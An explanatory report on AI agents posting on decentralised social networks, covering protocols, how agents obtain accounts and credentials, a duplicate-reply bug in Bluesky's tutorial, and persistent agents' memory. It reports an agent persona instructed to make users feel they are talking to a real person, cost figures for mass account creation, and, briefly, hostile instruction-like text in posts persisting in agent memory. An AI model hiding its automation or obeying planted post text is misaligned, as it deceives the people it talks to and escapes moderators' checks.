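# AI agents on decentralised social networks: access, risks and safeguards

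## Decentralised social networks and the agents that use them

A decentralised social network is an online service for posting, following and replying that no single company owns or controls. Independent people and organisations run its parts, which work as one network because they share a protocol, a public set of rules for exchanging messages. Mastodon, Bluesky, Farcaster and Nostr are examples, though their designs differ.

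Some accounts on these networks belong to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions such as what to post, whom to answer and which accounts to follow. Its operator, the person or company that sets up and runs the agent, gives it instructions and access, and can then leave it unattended.

On a centralised platform such as X, formerly Twitter, one company stores every account, writes the rules and decides which programs may connect. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of how people on Mastodon and Bluesky judge generative AI, describes both networks as redistributing that control. Mastodon divides it among separate servers, each with its own rules. On Bluesky, hosting, feeds and moderation can each have a different provider. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's creator, wrote in a 2018 essay quoted in Mastodon's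 documentation that a decentralised network "deliberately relinquishes control of the platform owner, by essentially not having one".

### One post, from author to reader

Suppose Alice writes a post and Ben, who follows her, reads it a minute later.

On Mastodon, Alice and Ben each have an account on a server, and the two servers may belong to strangers. Mastodon is free software that anyone can install, and the person or group that runs a server is its administrator. People on different servers can exchange posts, much as a Gmail user can write to someone at Outlook. The ActivityPub protocol carries the posts. Its draft standard, published by W3C (2017), the web's standards body, gives every account an outbox for what it sends and an inbox for what it receives. Alice's app passes her post to her server, which stores it in her outbox. The server then sends a copy to the inbox of everyone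 the post is addressed to, a step that O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* assigns to a separate delivery component. Ben's server should check that the post really came from Alice's. It saves the post in its database and shows it to Ben when he opens his app.

No Mastodon server holds a copy of every post. According to Mastodon's user guide, servers have no shared global state, so each one shows only the posts that have reached it, usually because one of its users follows the author.

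Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which divides the work of delivering a post among separate services. *Authenticated Transfer* (Newbold and Holmgren, 2025), an overview by two of the protocol's designers, describes the stages. Alice's app sends her post to her personal data server (PDS), which hosts her account's records. The PDS signs the post, adds it to her public repository and broadcasts the change. A relay subscribes to all the PDSs it knows of and merges their broadcasts into one stream, the firehose. An indexing service called an AppView reads the firehose, counts likes and assembles replies into threads. Ben's app requests his timeline from the AppView and receives Alice's post in it.

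Alice's account has a permanent DID (decentralised identifier), which stays the same if she changes her name or moves to another PDS. Newbold and Holmgren say their goal is a network with "no single party in exclusive control" of any part of it. In practice, the network has been more centralised than that. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) says the company Bluesky Social PBC operates the core services, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found it running the default relay and firehose. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) mentions two efforts begun since then to build alternatives, Blacksky and Eurosky. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, now has a working group on the protocol, announced in April in AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* (2026).

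Farcaster and Nostr rely on cryptographic keys. Software signs a message with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Farcaster registers accounts and their keys on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and keeps posts on a separate network of servers. Neynar's *Architecture* calls this design a hybrid. Alice's app signs her post with a signer key, which can post for her account but does not own it, and sends the post to one server. The post spreads within seconds to all the other servers, each of which stores a copy of the entire network, according to Neynar's developer guide. Ben's app can read the post from any of them. The word "decentralised" calls for some caution here, because Neynar is a company that bought Farcaster and, according to its announcement *Build where your users are*, now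 maintains the protocol and runs the main app.

Nostr has no registration. Alice's software generates a pair of keys, and the public key is her account. As nostrcg's *How Nostr Works* explains, her app signs her post and sends it to several relays, which are simple servers that store posts and answer requests for them. The relays check the signature but need not coordinate with or trust one another. Ben's app requests posts signed with Alice's key from the relays it is connected to, and checks the signature again. If one relay rejects Alice's posts, she can use another, and Ben can still find them if his app connects to it.

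### Accounts, credentials and the programs that hold them

An account is the identity under which posts appear. On Mastodon it is an entry in one server's database; on the AT Protocol it is a decentralised identifier (DID) that points to a host; on Farcaster it is an entry on a blockchain. A credential, such as a password, an access token or a signature, proves that a program may act for the account. Nostr combines the two, since anyone who holds the private key can post as the account.

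Programs use these credentials through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from software. A phone app uses an API when its owner taps "post", and so does a program running unattended. A valid request with a valid credential contains very little information about what composed the text.

A scripted bot is an automated account that follows fixed rules and does not use a language model to make decisions. For instance, it might post a storm warning whenever the weather office issues one. An AI agent has more freedom, though less than the word "autonomous" suggests. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social site built for AI agents, uses the term "delegated agency" to mean that people define the instructions and the program carries them out continuously, reacting to what other accounts post. The operator sets the persona and limits,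 and the model chooses what to write and whom to send it to.

Many programs fall on the border between scripted bots and agents. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) describes scripts that posted AI-written replies to popular posts on X as soon as those posts appeared. A fixed rule chose the target, and a model only wrote the text.

An assistant that reads a network without posting to it differs from an agent that posts, even if its makers describe it in the same terms. Jay Graber, Bluesky's chief innovation officer, called the company's product Attie an "agentic social app", according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*. A user types a request for, say, experimental electronic music, and Attie builds that user a feed of matching posts. Researchers also read without posting. Salathé and Mohanty (2025), in *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial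 Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring*, passed more than 90 million Mastodon posts through a language model to look for signs of illness and public mood. Reading on that scale adds no automated posts to users' conversations, but it raises its own questions about consent, and some Mastodon servers forbid it.

### Why builders of agents favour open protocols

Cameron (2026) makes the fullest case for the protocol in *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence*, complaining that on most platforms agents face throttled APIs, arbitrary bans and no lasting identity. Cameron works at Letta, a company that makes infrastructure for persistent agents, and runs several such agents on Bluesky. Gasquez made much the same argument in *AT Protocol for Agents* (May 2026) and showed that one web request, with no key or login, returns a person's latest Bluesky posts.

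A program needs a credential to write to the AT Protocol network, but it doesn't need a company's approval. The protocol uses OAuth, a standard that lets an account's owner grant a program limited permissions without sharing the password. Most platforms require the developer to register the program first. The AT Protocol has many hosts and apps, and Newbold and Holmgren note that it has no single authority to register or revoke programs.

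Bluesky also has a firehose, a live stream of public posts from across the network, which *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists as publicly accessible. An agent connected to it can read posts as they appear, including those in conversations it was not invited to join. Mastodon has nothing comparable. Farcaster comes close, since every server holds the whole network, while a Nostr program sees only the relays it connects to. The firehose is therefore mainly an advantage of Bluesky, and it is probably a major reason agents gathered there. In *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere*, Swift (2026) quotes the organisers of a Letta meet-up as saying that "the largest population of social agents exists on Bluesky". Letta has an interest in making this claim, but Swift, who declares no such interest, also found a surprising number of agents there.

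The promise of an identity that no company can revoke has more limits than its advocates acknowledge. Cameron writes that if Bluesky vanished tomorrow, an agent could move to another host with its reputation intact. The protocol allows this, but the host normally holds the key that signs an account's posts. According to AT Protocol's *Protocol Overview*, leaving without the host's help requires a backup of the data and a second key, called a rotation key, that the user holds. Bluesky manages keys for its users by default, so an operator who never arranged for a separate key depends on the host's goodwill about as much as any other customer. Mastodon offers even less portability, because a user can transfer followers to an account on another server, but it is a new account with a new address.

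Some researchers have started to design systems for agents on Nostr. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) uses a Nostr key as an agent's lasting identity and adds signed records in which an operator grants the agent narrow powers and other parties vouch for it. The software verified records offline in under a millisecond and settled a payment in about 157 milliseconds on a test network. These tests show that the design runs, but not whether operators will adopt it.

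X, by contrast, ended free API access in early 2023 and, according to Salathé and Mohanty, reportedly charged about $42,000 a month for its enterprise tier. They cite a survey of social media scholars in which 60% of Twitter-based projects had stalled, moved elsewhere or ended. X switched to pay-per-use pricing in February 2026. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) notes that small projects might now pay less than before, although typical users lost their free access. Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that the earlier options were flat plans of $200 and $5,000.

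For a conversational agent, X's rules on conduct matter more than the cost of access. Later that February, X began to block replies sent through its API unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted the replying account. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) attributes the change to floods of machine-written replies. X's *Developer Agreement* pages also require the company's approval before anyone deploys AI-generated replies. X requires a label on automated accounts and forbids developers to bypass the official API. An agent that starts conversations with strangers cannot operate within those terms. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described the reply limit as closing "the front door". Mastodon and Nostr have no single entry point that one company can close.

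### From scripted bots to persistent agents

Designers planned for automated accounts from early on. The vocabulary ActivityPub uses has account types for applications and services as well as for people, and Mastodon treats accounts of either software type as bots.

Language models arrived on these networks in the spring of 2023. Programs such as AutoGPT, which let a model break a goal into steps and pursue them without further prompting, had become well known a few weeks earlier, and Bluesky was an invitation-only beta that had opened in February. That April, *Enabling an autonomous LLM to manage a profile*, by the developer iammatthias, described connecting a similar program, AI-Legion, to Bluesky. iammatthias gave AI-Legion the technical definitions of Bluesky's client software and prompted it to write its own connection to the network. After much trial and error, the program could use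 at least twelve actions. It could post, read its timeline, check notifications, and like, repost, follow or mute, and it could undo most of these.

The model's instructions were nine short lines. It was to post "organically", be engaging without spamming, avoid emojis and hashtags, and "enhance the human tone". None of the lines required it to disclose that it was a program. Another limited it to the three most recent posts whenever it read the timeline, because Bluesky's full response quickly filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. iammatthias also reported a huge spike in charges for the month and advised against leaving the program running for long. The experiment showed that a hobbyist could hand a profile to a language model within weeks of the tools appearing, but it did not produce an account that could sustain itself.

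By 2025 builders had largely overcome those limits. The agents that Swift surveyed in February 2026, including Void and Strix, wake on a schedule and keep memories that they can revise. Cameron counted only "tens of agents" on the AT Protocol in January 2026, although Void alone had published more than 30,000 posts by then. Growth was faster elsewhere. Moltbook, which is a single site rather than a decentralised network, reached 1.5 million agent accounts, according to Swift. Neynar advertises Farcaster as home to thousands of "developers and agents", without giving separate figures for each. The open networks also had waves of automated sign-ups in 2026.

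### Access without a gatekeeper

Salathé and Mohanty list among Mastodon's strengths that no company can shut off access to data across the whole network at once. This benefits researchers who lost years of work when Twitter closed its API, but it also protects an operator with a thousand unattended accounts. The protocols accept valid credentials and well-formed requests, which a spammer's software can supply as easily as a hobbyist's.

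Server and relay operators can still exclude an account, but only from the part of the network they control. A Mastodon administrator can suspend an account, but its operator can then sign up on another server or set one up. A PDS host can take an account down, but an operator who hosts their own account will not do so. A Nostr relay can refuse a key, but the key remains valid on every other relay. The AT Protocol's designers chose this deliberately. Their overview separates "speech", a permissive base layer where anyone may publish, from "reach", the layer of indexes and apps that determines who sees what.

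When most people use the same app, the company that runs it can have a lot of control over which accounts they see. Bluesky's company can hide an account from everyone who relies on its AppView, and Neynar has similar power over readers of the main Farcaster app. An account that Bluesky's app hides can still publish from its own PDS, and any other app can show it. Both networks were designed to encourage the growth of independent hosts and apps, which reduces the companies' power as they gain users.

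## How an agent obtains an account

An agent needs an account to post. In most cases, its human operator fills in the same sign-up form as anyone else and then gives the agent a credential. An agent can also try to sign up by itself, and how far it gets without a person depends on the network. On some Mastodon servers a moderator reads every application, whereas Nostr has no application process.

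### Mastodon

To join an existing Mastodon server, an applicant accepts its rules and supplies a username, an email address and a password, either on a web page or through Mastodon's API. The server checks that the username is free and that the administrator has not blocked the applicant. Mastodon's documentation describes two kinds of block, on email domains and on internet addresses.

The server then sends a link to the email address, and the account stays inactive until someone opens the link. This shows that the applicant can read mail at that address, but an agent with a mailbox can complete the step without a person.

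Some servers require applicants to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, when they confirm their email address. It is the only automatic step designed to require a person. Mastodon's documentation lists it as optional, so each administrator decides whether to install it.

Administrators also choose whether registration is open, closed or subject to approval. If approval is required, the form asks why the applicant wants to join, and a moderator reads the answer before the account can be used. Since early 2024, the software has switched open servers to approval when their moderators have been inactive for about a week. The moderator sees a username, an email address, an IP address and perhaps a few sentences, but cannot tell who or what wrote them. One agent has already tried to join a dozen Mastodon servers, so moderators cannot assume that every applicant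 is a person.

An operator who runs their own server faces none of these checks, because the operator is the administrator. Running a server takes a domain name, a machine connected to the internet and a way to send email. Someone used to managing servers can probably install the software in an afternoon. The operator can then use a command-line tool to create accounts and mark them as confirmed and approved. No central body licenses new servers. However, all the accounts share one domain, so another server's administrator can block them all at once by refusing all exchange with that domain, which is called defederation.

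### Bluesky and the AT Protocol

On the AT Protocol, the applicant first needs a PDS to hold the account's records. Most people use one run by the Bluesky company, often without realising they have chosen one. To sign up with Bluesky, the applicant enters an email address, a password, a date of birth and a handle, then completes a challenge similar to a CAPTCHA. No moderator reads the application. Other hosts set their own conditions, and the standard PDS software lets an administrator require an invite code.

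The PDS then creates the account's DID, its permanent identifier. Usually it writes a short record containing the account's public keys, handle and host, signs the record and sends it to a public directory. The DID is a shortened hash of this first record, computed from its contents, so anyone can detect a substitute record because its hash would not match. The directory checks the record's form and signature, but not who applied or whether the applicant already has other accounts.

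The handle is the readable name and is always a domain name. New accounts usually get a free handle under the host's domain. An applicant who owns a domain can use that instead by adding the DID to the domain's settings or to a file on its website. Other software accepts the handle only if the domain points to the DID and the DID's record points back to the domain.

AT Protocol's official tutorial for automated accounts, *Build an Agent*, starts after this stage. It recommends making a separate account for the bot and generating an app password, a secondary password that lets a program use the account and that the owner can revoke separately. The developer saves this password, the handle and the address of the PDS in a settings file so that the program can log in. The tutorial also adds a bot label to the profile, which it calls a best practice, but the account works without one.

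An operator can also run a PDS, which again requires a domain and a small server, and create accounts there without Bluesky's form or challenge. These accounts can publish immediately, but their posts reach readers of the main Bluesky app only if a relay collects them. A relay's operator can limit how many accounts it takes from one host or drop the host entirely.

### Nostr

Creating a Nostr account takes a fraction of a second and does not require an internet connection. The software picks a random 256-bit number as the private key and calculates the public key from it. As far as anyone knows, it is infeasible to work out the private key from the public key. There are so many possible keys that two users will practically never pick the same one. The account exists once the keys have been generated, even though no other computer has a record of it yet.

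An agent can obtain an account without supplying a name, address or payment, and without passing any checks. The first check happens when the agent sends a post to a relay, which verifies the signature. Some relays also charge for access or accept posts only from known keys, but these conditions apply only to using those relays. Usernames are not unique, so any number of accounts can use the name Alice. An account can also display a name tied to a domain, but the domain's website must list the matching public key.

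A person only has to start the program. Losing the private key means losing the account, because no company or administrator can reset the key.

### Farcaster's guide for agents

Farcaster keeps its register of accounts on a blockchain, so signing up means sending transactions and paying for them. According to Farcaster's *Accounts*, any Ethereum address can register. Ethereum is a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, and an address belongs to whoever holds the matching private key. The account also needs a username, storage space and a key for posting. Farcaster warns that these steps can be tedious with an ordinary wallet, the software that holds a person's keys and money, and recommends an app that handles them. Software can produce the required signatures automatically, and Neynar has published instructions for it.

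Neynar's *Create Farcaster Account Autonomously (For AI Agents)* first directs human developers to a different page. The rest is for an agent that can run commands on a computer. The agent downloads a toolkit that covers the steps from an empty wallet to a first post.

The agent first creates a wallet by generating a private key and an address. It then needs money, so Neynar tells it to "ask your human" and supplies the wording of a request for about $1 in ether (Ethereum's currency) or USDC (a token pegged to the dollar). This is the only step that requires a person. That person may have had to prove their identity to the exchange that sold them the currency, but Farcaster receives none of that information.

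An agent with money in its own wallet could pay for an account without asking anyone. Neynar's *Building AI Agents on Farcaster* (2025) describes hypothetical agents that earn tips or trading fees into their own wallets.

Once the wallet is funded, a single command registers the account. The toolkit finds the money and converts it into what it needs on Optimism and Base, two blockchains that are cheaper to use than Ethereum. It then calls a contract on Optimism that assigns the agent's address a Farcaster ID, the number that identifies the account. The price includes one unit of storage, according to Farcaster's *ID Gateway*. The address must not already own an ID, and Farcaster's *Contracts* confirms that an address can own only one at a time. A person can still hold several accounts, since anyone can create another address for free.

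The agent next needs a signer key, so that it does not have to post with the key that controls the wallet's money. The toolkit creates one and calls another contract to add it to the account. That contract requires a signature from a "requestor", which is often the app that will post for the user. But Farcaster also lets the account be its own requestor, and the toolkit uses this option, so no app developer has to approve the key.

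The toolkit then waits for Neynar's server to register the new account, which can take up to a minute, and submits the first post. Neynar charges a tenth of a cent for each submission. The agent pays using x402, a method for attaching payments to individual web requests, so it does not need a subscription. Finally, the toolkit saves the agent's keys in an unencrypted file. Neynar warns that anyone who can read the file controls the account and the money.

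The agent can also set a picture, a biography and a username of up to 16 characters. The biography in Neynar's example reads "I am an autonomous AI agent", but the procedure works with any other text. Neynar also offers the toolkit as an add-on for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. OpenClaw users can install the add-on with one command.

### Neynar's portal for developers

Human developers follow a different process in Neynar's developer portal, where clicking "Create Agent" gives them a working account and an identifier for its signer key. The developer's program posts through Neynar using that identifier and an API key, and doesn't need to handle cryptocurrency. Neynar pays the registration cost and says it therefore limits how many agents each developer can create. It advises creating no more than one for testing.

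Registration through the guide for agents has no such limit, because the agent's wallet pays. The portal's limit therefore protects Neynar's budget but does little to control how many agents join Farcaster, since a developer who reaches it can still register more accounts at their own expense. However, Neynar knows which customer created each agent in the portal, whereas registration through the guide shows only an address.

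### Who runs Farcaster and what it charges

In July 2025, Neynar's *Building AI Agents on Farcaster* promised developers "full assurance that they won't get banned or removed from Farcaster", because an agent could always post directly to the protocol. The promise was already too strong, since registering an account on a blockchain does not require any server to store its posts or any app to show them. Neynar was then a supplier to Farcaster, but it has had much more influence over whether posts are stored and shown since January 2026, when Rish and Manan announced in *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster* that the company was buying the network from its developer, Merkle.

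One way to join without Neynar is through Quilcast, a small open-source app that creates new accounts from the user's browser. It connects to Hypersnap, a Farcaster network run by a different project, Quilibrium. Quilcast's stated price in November 2026 was roughly $0.20 in ether, which covered the account, a signing key and a username.

That is the same base price as in July 2025, but it follows steep cuts. In 2023, Srinivasan's *FIP-12* put the fee at $5 a year for each unit of storage. By October 2024, signing up cost $2, according to dylan's meeting notes, *Growth(Channels and Frames), Direct Casts, Hubs, Reducing Sign Up Casts, SIWF*, which describe spam as the obstacle to a lower price.

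The cut to $0.20 came from *FIP*, a Farcaster improvement proposal by v, danromero and colleagues. They reported that about half of the people who reached the payment screen in Warpcast, then the main app, left without paying. Their long-term target was about five cents, roughly what an app pays to verify a phone number. They rejected a free tier because an allowance small enough to be safe would be little use to ordinary people, and spammers could still exploit it. They also cut each unit of storage to about an eighth of its previous size and limited each unit to 200 messages a day.

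Dune, a blockchain data company, reported that Farcaster opened free sign-ups on 25 October 2025. The fee evidently survived, since Quilcast was still quoting it a year later. The main app probably began paying the fee for new users. The July proposal had suggested this for people who pass checks against Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many accounts that appear to be separate participants. Neynar also lets other apps register accounts for their users, but it requires the recipient to accept the account by signing a message with a particular wallet. An agent that deals directly with the contract pays the fee itself and bypasses any app's checks.

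### The first account and the ten-thousandth

Most of these costs are minor for a hobbyist with one agent but matter more to someone who wants thousands of accounts. Which costs recur with every account depends on the network. The table excludes the cost of running the agents afterwards.

| Route | Money for the first account | Money for the ten-thousandth | Human effort | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
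| Mastodon, existing server | None | None | A form and an email link for each account; a CAPTCHA on some servers | A moderator's decision on each account where the server requires it |
| Mastodon, own server | A domain and a server | Almost nothing extra | Hours of setup, then very little per account | None to create accounts; other servers can block the domain |
| AT Protocol, Bluesky's PDS | None | None | A form and a challenge for each account | None in advance; the company can suspend accounts |
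| AT Protocol, own PDS | A domain and a small server | Almost nothing extra | Some setup, then very little per account | None to create accounts; relays can limit or drop the host |
| Nostr | None | None | Starting the program | None to create accounts; each relay decides what it accepts |
| Farcaster, Neynar's guide for agents | About $0.50 | About $0.50 | Sending money to the wallet | None |
| Farcaster, Neynar's developer portal | None, as Neynar pays | Not available | A few clicks | Neynar's limit per developer |

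Farcaster is the only one of the four where the ten-thousandth account has a definite price. Neynar lists about $0.20 for the ID, $0.05 for the signer key, $0.05 for exchanging currencies, $0.10 to $0.20 for moving money between blockchains, and $0.001 for the first post. These add up to between $0.40 and $0.50, and Neynar gives the minimum as about $0.50. For 10,000 accounts:

10,000 × $0.50 = $5,000

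This estimate is probably high. Only about $0.25 of the $0.50 pays for the ID and the signer key, and the rest is mostly the cost of converting and moving money. Someone who already held the right currencies on the right blockchains would pay closer to $2,500, and at Quilcast's price the total would be $2,000. Under Farcaster's *Storage Registry*, each rented unit lasts one year, so renewing one unit for every account would cost another $2,000 a year at the current price.

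At the $2 fee of October 2024, 10,000 accounts would have cost $20,000 before any charges for keys or transfers. According to the July 2025 proposal, 118,000 accounts signed up over four months in early 2025, nearly 1,000 a day, and paid $236,000 in fees. An operator with $5,000 could now buy as many accounts as the network gained in ten days during that period. Whether the price deters anyone depends on how much the accounts could earn.

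Mastodon and Bluesky charge nothing, but an operator using their public servers must fill in a form, give an email address and solve any puzzle for each account. Farcaster charges for accounts, and a person can pay for a batch in one transfer. Unlike a CAPTCHA, a fee is no harder for a program with money than for a person. This may be why Farcaster is the network whose maintainer invites agents to sign up by themselves.

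### What an account proves about its owner

These procedures prove some narrow things, but they do not establish whether an account belongs to a human, whether two accounts belong to different people, or who is behind an account.

A confirmed email address proves that someone could read the mailbox when the server sent the confirmation link. Normally, only the host sees the address, so readers cannot use it to judge the account. They have to trust that the host checked it, and an operator who runs the host can skip the check.

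Readers can learn more from an account's domain. If a newspaper's account on the AT Protocol uses the newspaper's own web address as its handle, the newspaper almost certainly authorised the account. Readers can infer this because they already know the domain. An unfamiliar domain shows only that somebody controls it, and a free handle such as alice.bsky.social shows only which host issued it. On Mastodon, the domain in an account's address identifies the server, which may have thousands of unrelated users. But users can link to their own website from their profile, and Mastodon marks the link as verified if the site links back. Even a well-known organisation's domain does not show whether a person or a program wrote a given post.

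A cryptographic signature proves that whoever signed a message had the key. It lets readers connect today's post to one from last year, which helps an agent build a reputation. It cannot show that the same party held the key both times, since the owner may have shared it or a thief may have copied it. On Farcaster, the owner can also openly transfer an account to another address, and can name a recovery address that can move it at any time. A buyer could therefore acquire an account with its ID, followers and history.

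## How an agent reads, decides and posts without a person present

Most AI agents are operated by a program that runs in a loop on a rented server or a home computer. The program uses a credential to log in to the agent's account, fetches new posts, passes them to a language model, publishes the model's reply, records what it has done and waits before starting again. The timer that ends each wait is called a heartbeat.

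### The posting loop

Suppose Alice tags an agent in a Bluesky post. The agent's program has already logged in by sending a handle and password to the account's host, which returned a temporary access token to attach to later requests. Bluesky's *Bots* advises developers to save and reuse this session because the network allows far fewer logins than posts. A program that logged in again at every heartbeat could soon hit the login limit and stop working.

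To find Alice's post, the program requests the account's notifications, the list of mentions, replies, likes and follows that a person would see in the app. It has to repeat this request regularly, which programmers call polling. *A simple Claude AI Bot that uses the Claude API* polls every 10 seconds, and Skyware's *Listening to Events* describes a library that polls for the developer. An agent that reads only its notifications finds only people who have already interacted with it. An agent that reads the firehose instead needs a cheap filter, such as a keyword search, because sending every post to a model would cost far too much.

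The program then builds a prompt from the agent's written instructions, Alice's post and sometimes the conversation above it. The model returns text, and in the simplest agents the program always publishes it, so every mention gets exactly one reply.

More elaborate agents give the model tools, which are actions such as posting, liking or searching that the program carries out when the model requests them. *Strix the Stateful Agent* (Kellogg, 2025) describes Strix, an assistant that Kellogg built to help manage ADHD and that talks to Kellogg mainly through the chat service Discord. The first version answered each message once. After replies and reactions became tools, Strix could acknowledge a request with a tick, work on it for a while and then report back. It also began to ignore some messages, and Kellogg's explanation was that they were boring.

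Finally, the program records which posts it has handled, then waits. Some agents wait a few seconds, and Strix waits two hours.

### What each credential permits

The operator chooses which credential the program holds, and this choice limits the damage if the program misbehaves or somebody steals the credential.

| Credential | What it permits | What it does not permit | How the owner revokes it |
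|---|---|---|---|
| App password (AT Protocol) | Almost all everyday use, including posting, deleting posts, following and editing the profile | Deleting or moving the account, or making more app passwords | Delete it in the account's settings; the main password still works |
| OAuth token with limited scope (AT Protocol, Mastodon) | Only the actions the owner approved, such as creating posts | Everything else | Withdraw the program's access in the account's settings |
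| Signer key (Farcaster) | Posting, liking, following and editing the profile | Transferring the account, adding keys or spending the wallet's money | Send a blockchain transaction from the owner's wallet |
| Private key (Nostr) | Everything | Nothing | The owner cannot revoke it |

An app password mainly protects the owner's control of the account. p3nGu1nZz's *Automating Bluesky for AI Agents* describes AT-bot, a tool that exchanges an app password for access tokens and stores them in an encrypted file. Anyone who breaks into the automation can post as the agent and delete its earlier posts until the owner revokes the password.

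An OAuth token can grant much narrower access. An agent that only answers questions could have permission to create posts but not to follow people, change its profile or delete anything. The loss of autonomy is easy to predict, since the agent cannot take any action the operator did not permit, even a useful one such as deleting a reply that turned out to be wrong.

OAuth takes more work to set up because a person has to approve the program, usually in a browser. AT Protocol's *Welcome to the New atproto.com* (2026) announced a separate OAuth tutorial. *Build an Agent* uses an app password, so hobbyists who follow it will start with the credential that grants broader access.

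When an operator removes a Farcaster signer key, the network's servers delete the messages that the key signed, so an agent that has always used one key loses its entire posting history.

### A fault in the official tutorial

*Build an Agent*, which AT Protocol launched with its redesigned website on 17 February 2026, first creates a scripted bot that posts a smiley every three hours. The last part turns this into an agent that answers people. Its code repeats five steps:

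1. Once a minute, the program requests the account's latest 20 notifications.
2. It skips any notification that is not a mention, and any mention marked as read.
3. For each mention that remains, it fetches the thread and takes the text of the post that tagged the agent.
4. It sends that text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to play a mystical fortune-teller called The Oracle.
5. It publishes the model's answer as a reply.

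The code in the version of AT Protocol's tutorial online in June 2026 never marks a mention as read. Fetching notifications does not do this automatically, and the code does not send the separate request, documented in Bluesky's *app.bsky.notification.updateSeen*, that tells the server an account has seen its notifications. The server therefore still lists the mention as unread a minute later, and the program answers it again. One question to The Oracle could produce up to 60 replies an hour, probably all worded differently, and the operator would pay for each call to the model.

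The repetition would end if 20 newer notifications pushed the mention off the list. Likes and follows count towards the 20, so this would happen quickly on a popular account but might take days on an obscure one. The repetition would probably also end if the operator opened the account's notifications in the Bluesky app, because the app marks them as seen. A developer who tested the agent with the app open might therefore never notice the fault. These are inferences from the code, not reports of an actual incident.

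The obvious fix is to add the missing request, which marks notifications as seen. The recommended order in FSharp.ATProto, a software library for the network, is to fetch notifications, process them and then mark them as seen. Farcaster developers have to do something similar, since Neynar's *Mark as seen* is also a separate request.

An agent that relies on Bluesky's read status to find new mentions can still reply twice or miss a mention. Bluesky's server stores one time for the whole account and treats every earlier notification as read. If the agent replies to Alice and crashes before updating that time, it will reply to her again when it restarts. If it updates the time after a long batch of replies, a mention that arrived during the batch may count as read even though the agent never answered it.

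Void had the opposite fault to the tutorial's. *Fix notification processing race condition* explains that the program marked notifications as seen before adding them to its queue, then skipped them because they looked read. The fix moved the marking to the end. Void's fuller source code, *a digital person for bluesky*, no longer depends on the read mark and instead checks each new notification against its own database of the posts it has handled.

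A record like Void's is also the better fix for the tutorial's program. The program should save the address of Alice's post before replying, and never reply to that address again, even if the server still lists the post as unread. If it crashes between saving and replying, Alice misses one answer, which is usually less of a nuisance than a stream of duplicates. The record takes a few lines of code and doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy, since the agent can still answer every new post as it likes.

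Duplicates can also occur because the tutorial's timer starts a new check every minute, even if the previous one is still waiting for the model. Two checks could then find the same mention and both answer it. *Cloudseeding* (*a tool to help your Letta AI agents navigate bluesky*) connects Bluesky to agents built with Letta's software. Its code prevents this overlap by skipping a check while an earlier one is still in progress, which may delay replies slightly.

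### Memory, personas and self-review

The Oracle replies to each person as if they had never spoken before. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent can refer to last week's conversation only if its program saved something about it and adds that to the prompt. Kellogg's instructions to Strix include the line "If you didn't write it down, you won't remember it next message."

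Void, Strix and Penny are persistent agents, whose programs save information in this way. Swift found that such agents have two other features in common besides the editable memory and the wake-up schedule: a text-based presence on a social network or chat service, and a written description of who the agent is.

Cameron Pfiffer of Letta built the Bluesky agent Void. Its README, *void*, which the agent wrote, describes three levels of memory. Core memory, which is part of every prompt, holds short blocks of text about the agent's persona, its social surroundings and the people it talks to. The other two levels are a searchable store of past conversations and a larger archive of notes. *Void's Memory System Analysis*, by the developer of another Bluesky agent, phi, adds that Void keeps a separate block for each person. The program attaches a person's block when they write and removes it afterwards,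 so the prompt does not fill up with notes about everyone else.

Void also reads much more of a conversation than The Oracle does. The Oracle's program fetches the thread but sends the model only the post that tagged the agent. Void's program sends up to 40 levels of earlier posts and 10 levels of replies. Its prompt makes replying optional, and the model can instead use a tool to ignore the notification and give a reason. The program publishes the model's reasoning and tool calls as records on the AT Protocol, so outsiders can inspect some of what led to a post.

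Strix uses similar memory blocks, which its program places in front of each new message. According to *Is Strix Alive?* (Kellogg, 2026), these blocks contain the agent's identity and goals, an index of its files, and descriptions of its skills. The program also adds the last 40 entries of a journal the agent writes. Longer notes stay in files, which the model must open itself.

Penny is an agent belonging to a developer at Bluesky who goes by Hailey and calls it a "digital daughter". Penny works in trust and safety, keeps its own notes and blog on the AT Protocol, and had published nearly 4,000 posts by February 2026, according to Swift.

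The written persona can keep an account's style fairly consistent even if the operator switches to a different model. In *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, void writes, "The model is the engine, but the memory is the self." This describes the engineering well enough, though an agent's text about itself is poor evidence of an inner life. The persona may also affect whether people realise they are talking to software. *Update void* contains a 2025 instruction that "The user should always feel like they are conversing with a real person." An operator who wants people to know the account is automated has to write the opposite into the persona and also use the bot label.

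#### What happens at a scheduled review

By default, Void's program prompts the model every 10 minutes to reflect on recent events and update its memory. The program temporarily attaches journals for the current day, month and year for this review. If the model writes a post during the review, the program publishes it, so Void can post without being mentioned.

Strix's heartbeat starts a session every two hours, which Kellogg calls "perch time". The agent picks a task from a list, such as researching a topic or looking for errors in its own logs. Kellogg and Strix list silence as the default, and most sessions produce no message. In December 2025 Strix could read Bluesky through requests that need no login, but its listed tools did not include posting there. By February, Swift described Strix as posting about its research on Bluesky.

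Self-review introduces faults that a simple reply bot cannot have, such as acting on old text at the wrong moment. An agent's prompt fills up as conversations grow, so Letta's software periodically replaces older messages with a summary. Void's README describes a failure in which archived material appeared in the summary as current instructions and took over the agent's replies. The developers' remedy is a special prompt for the summariser, which barely limits the agent's autonomy but depends on the model following it. The posts an agent reads can also contain hostile text written to look like instructions, and the agent's memory may preserve that text long after the post has gone.

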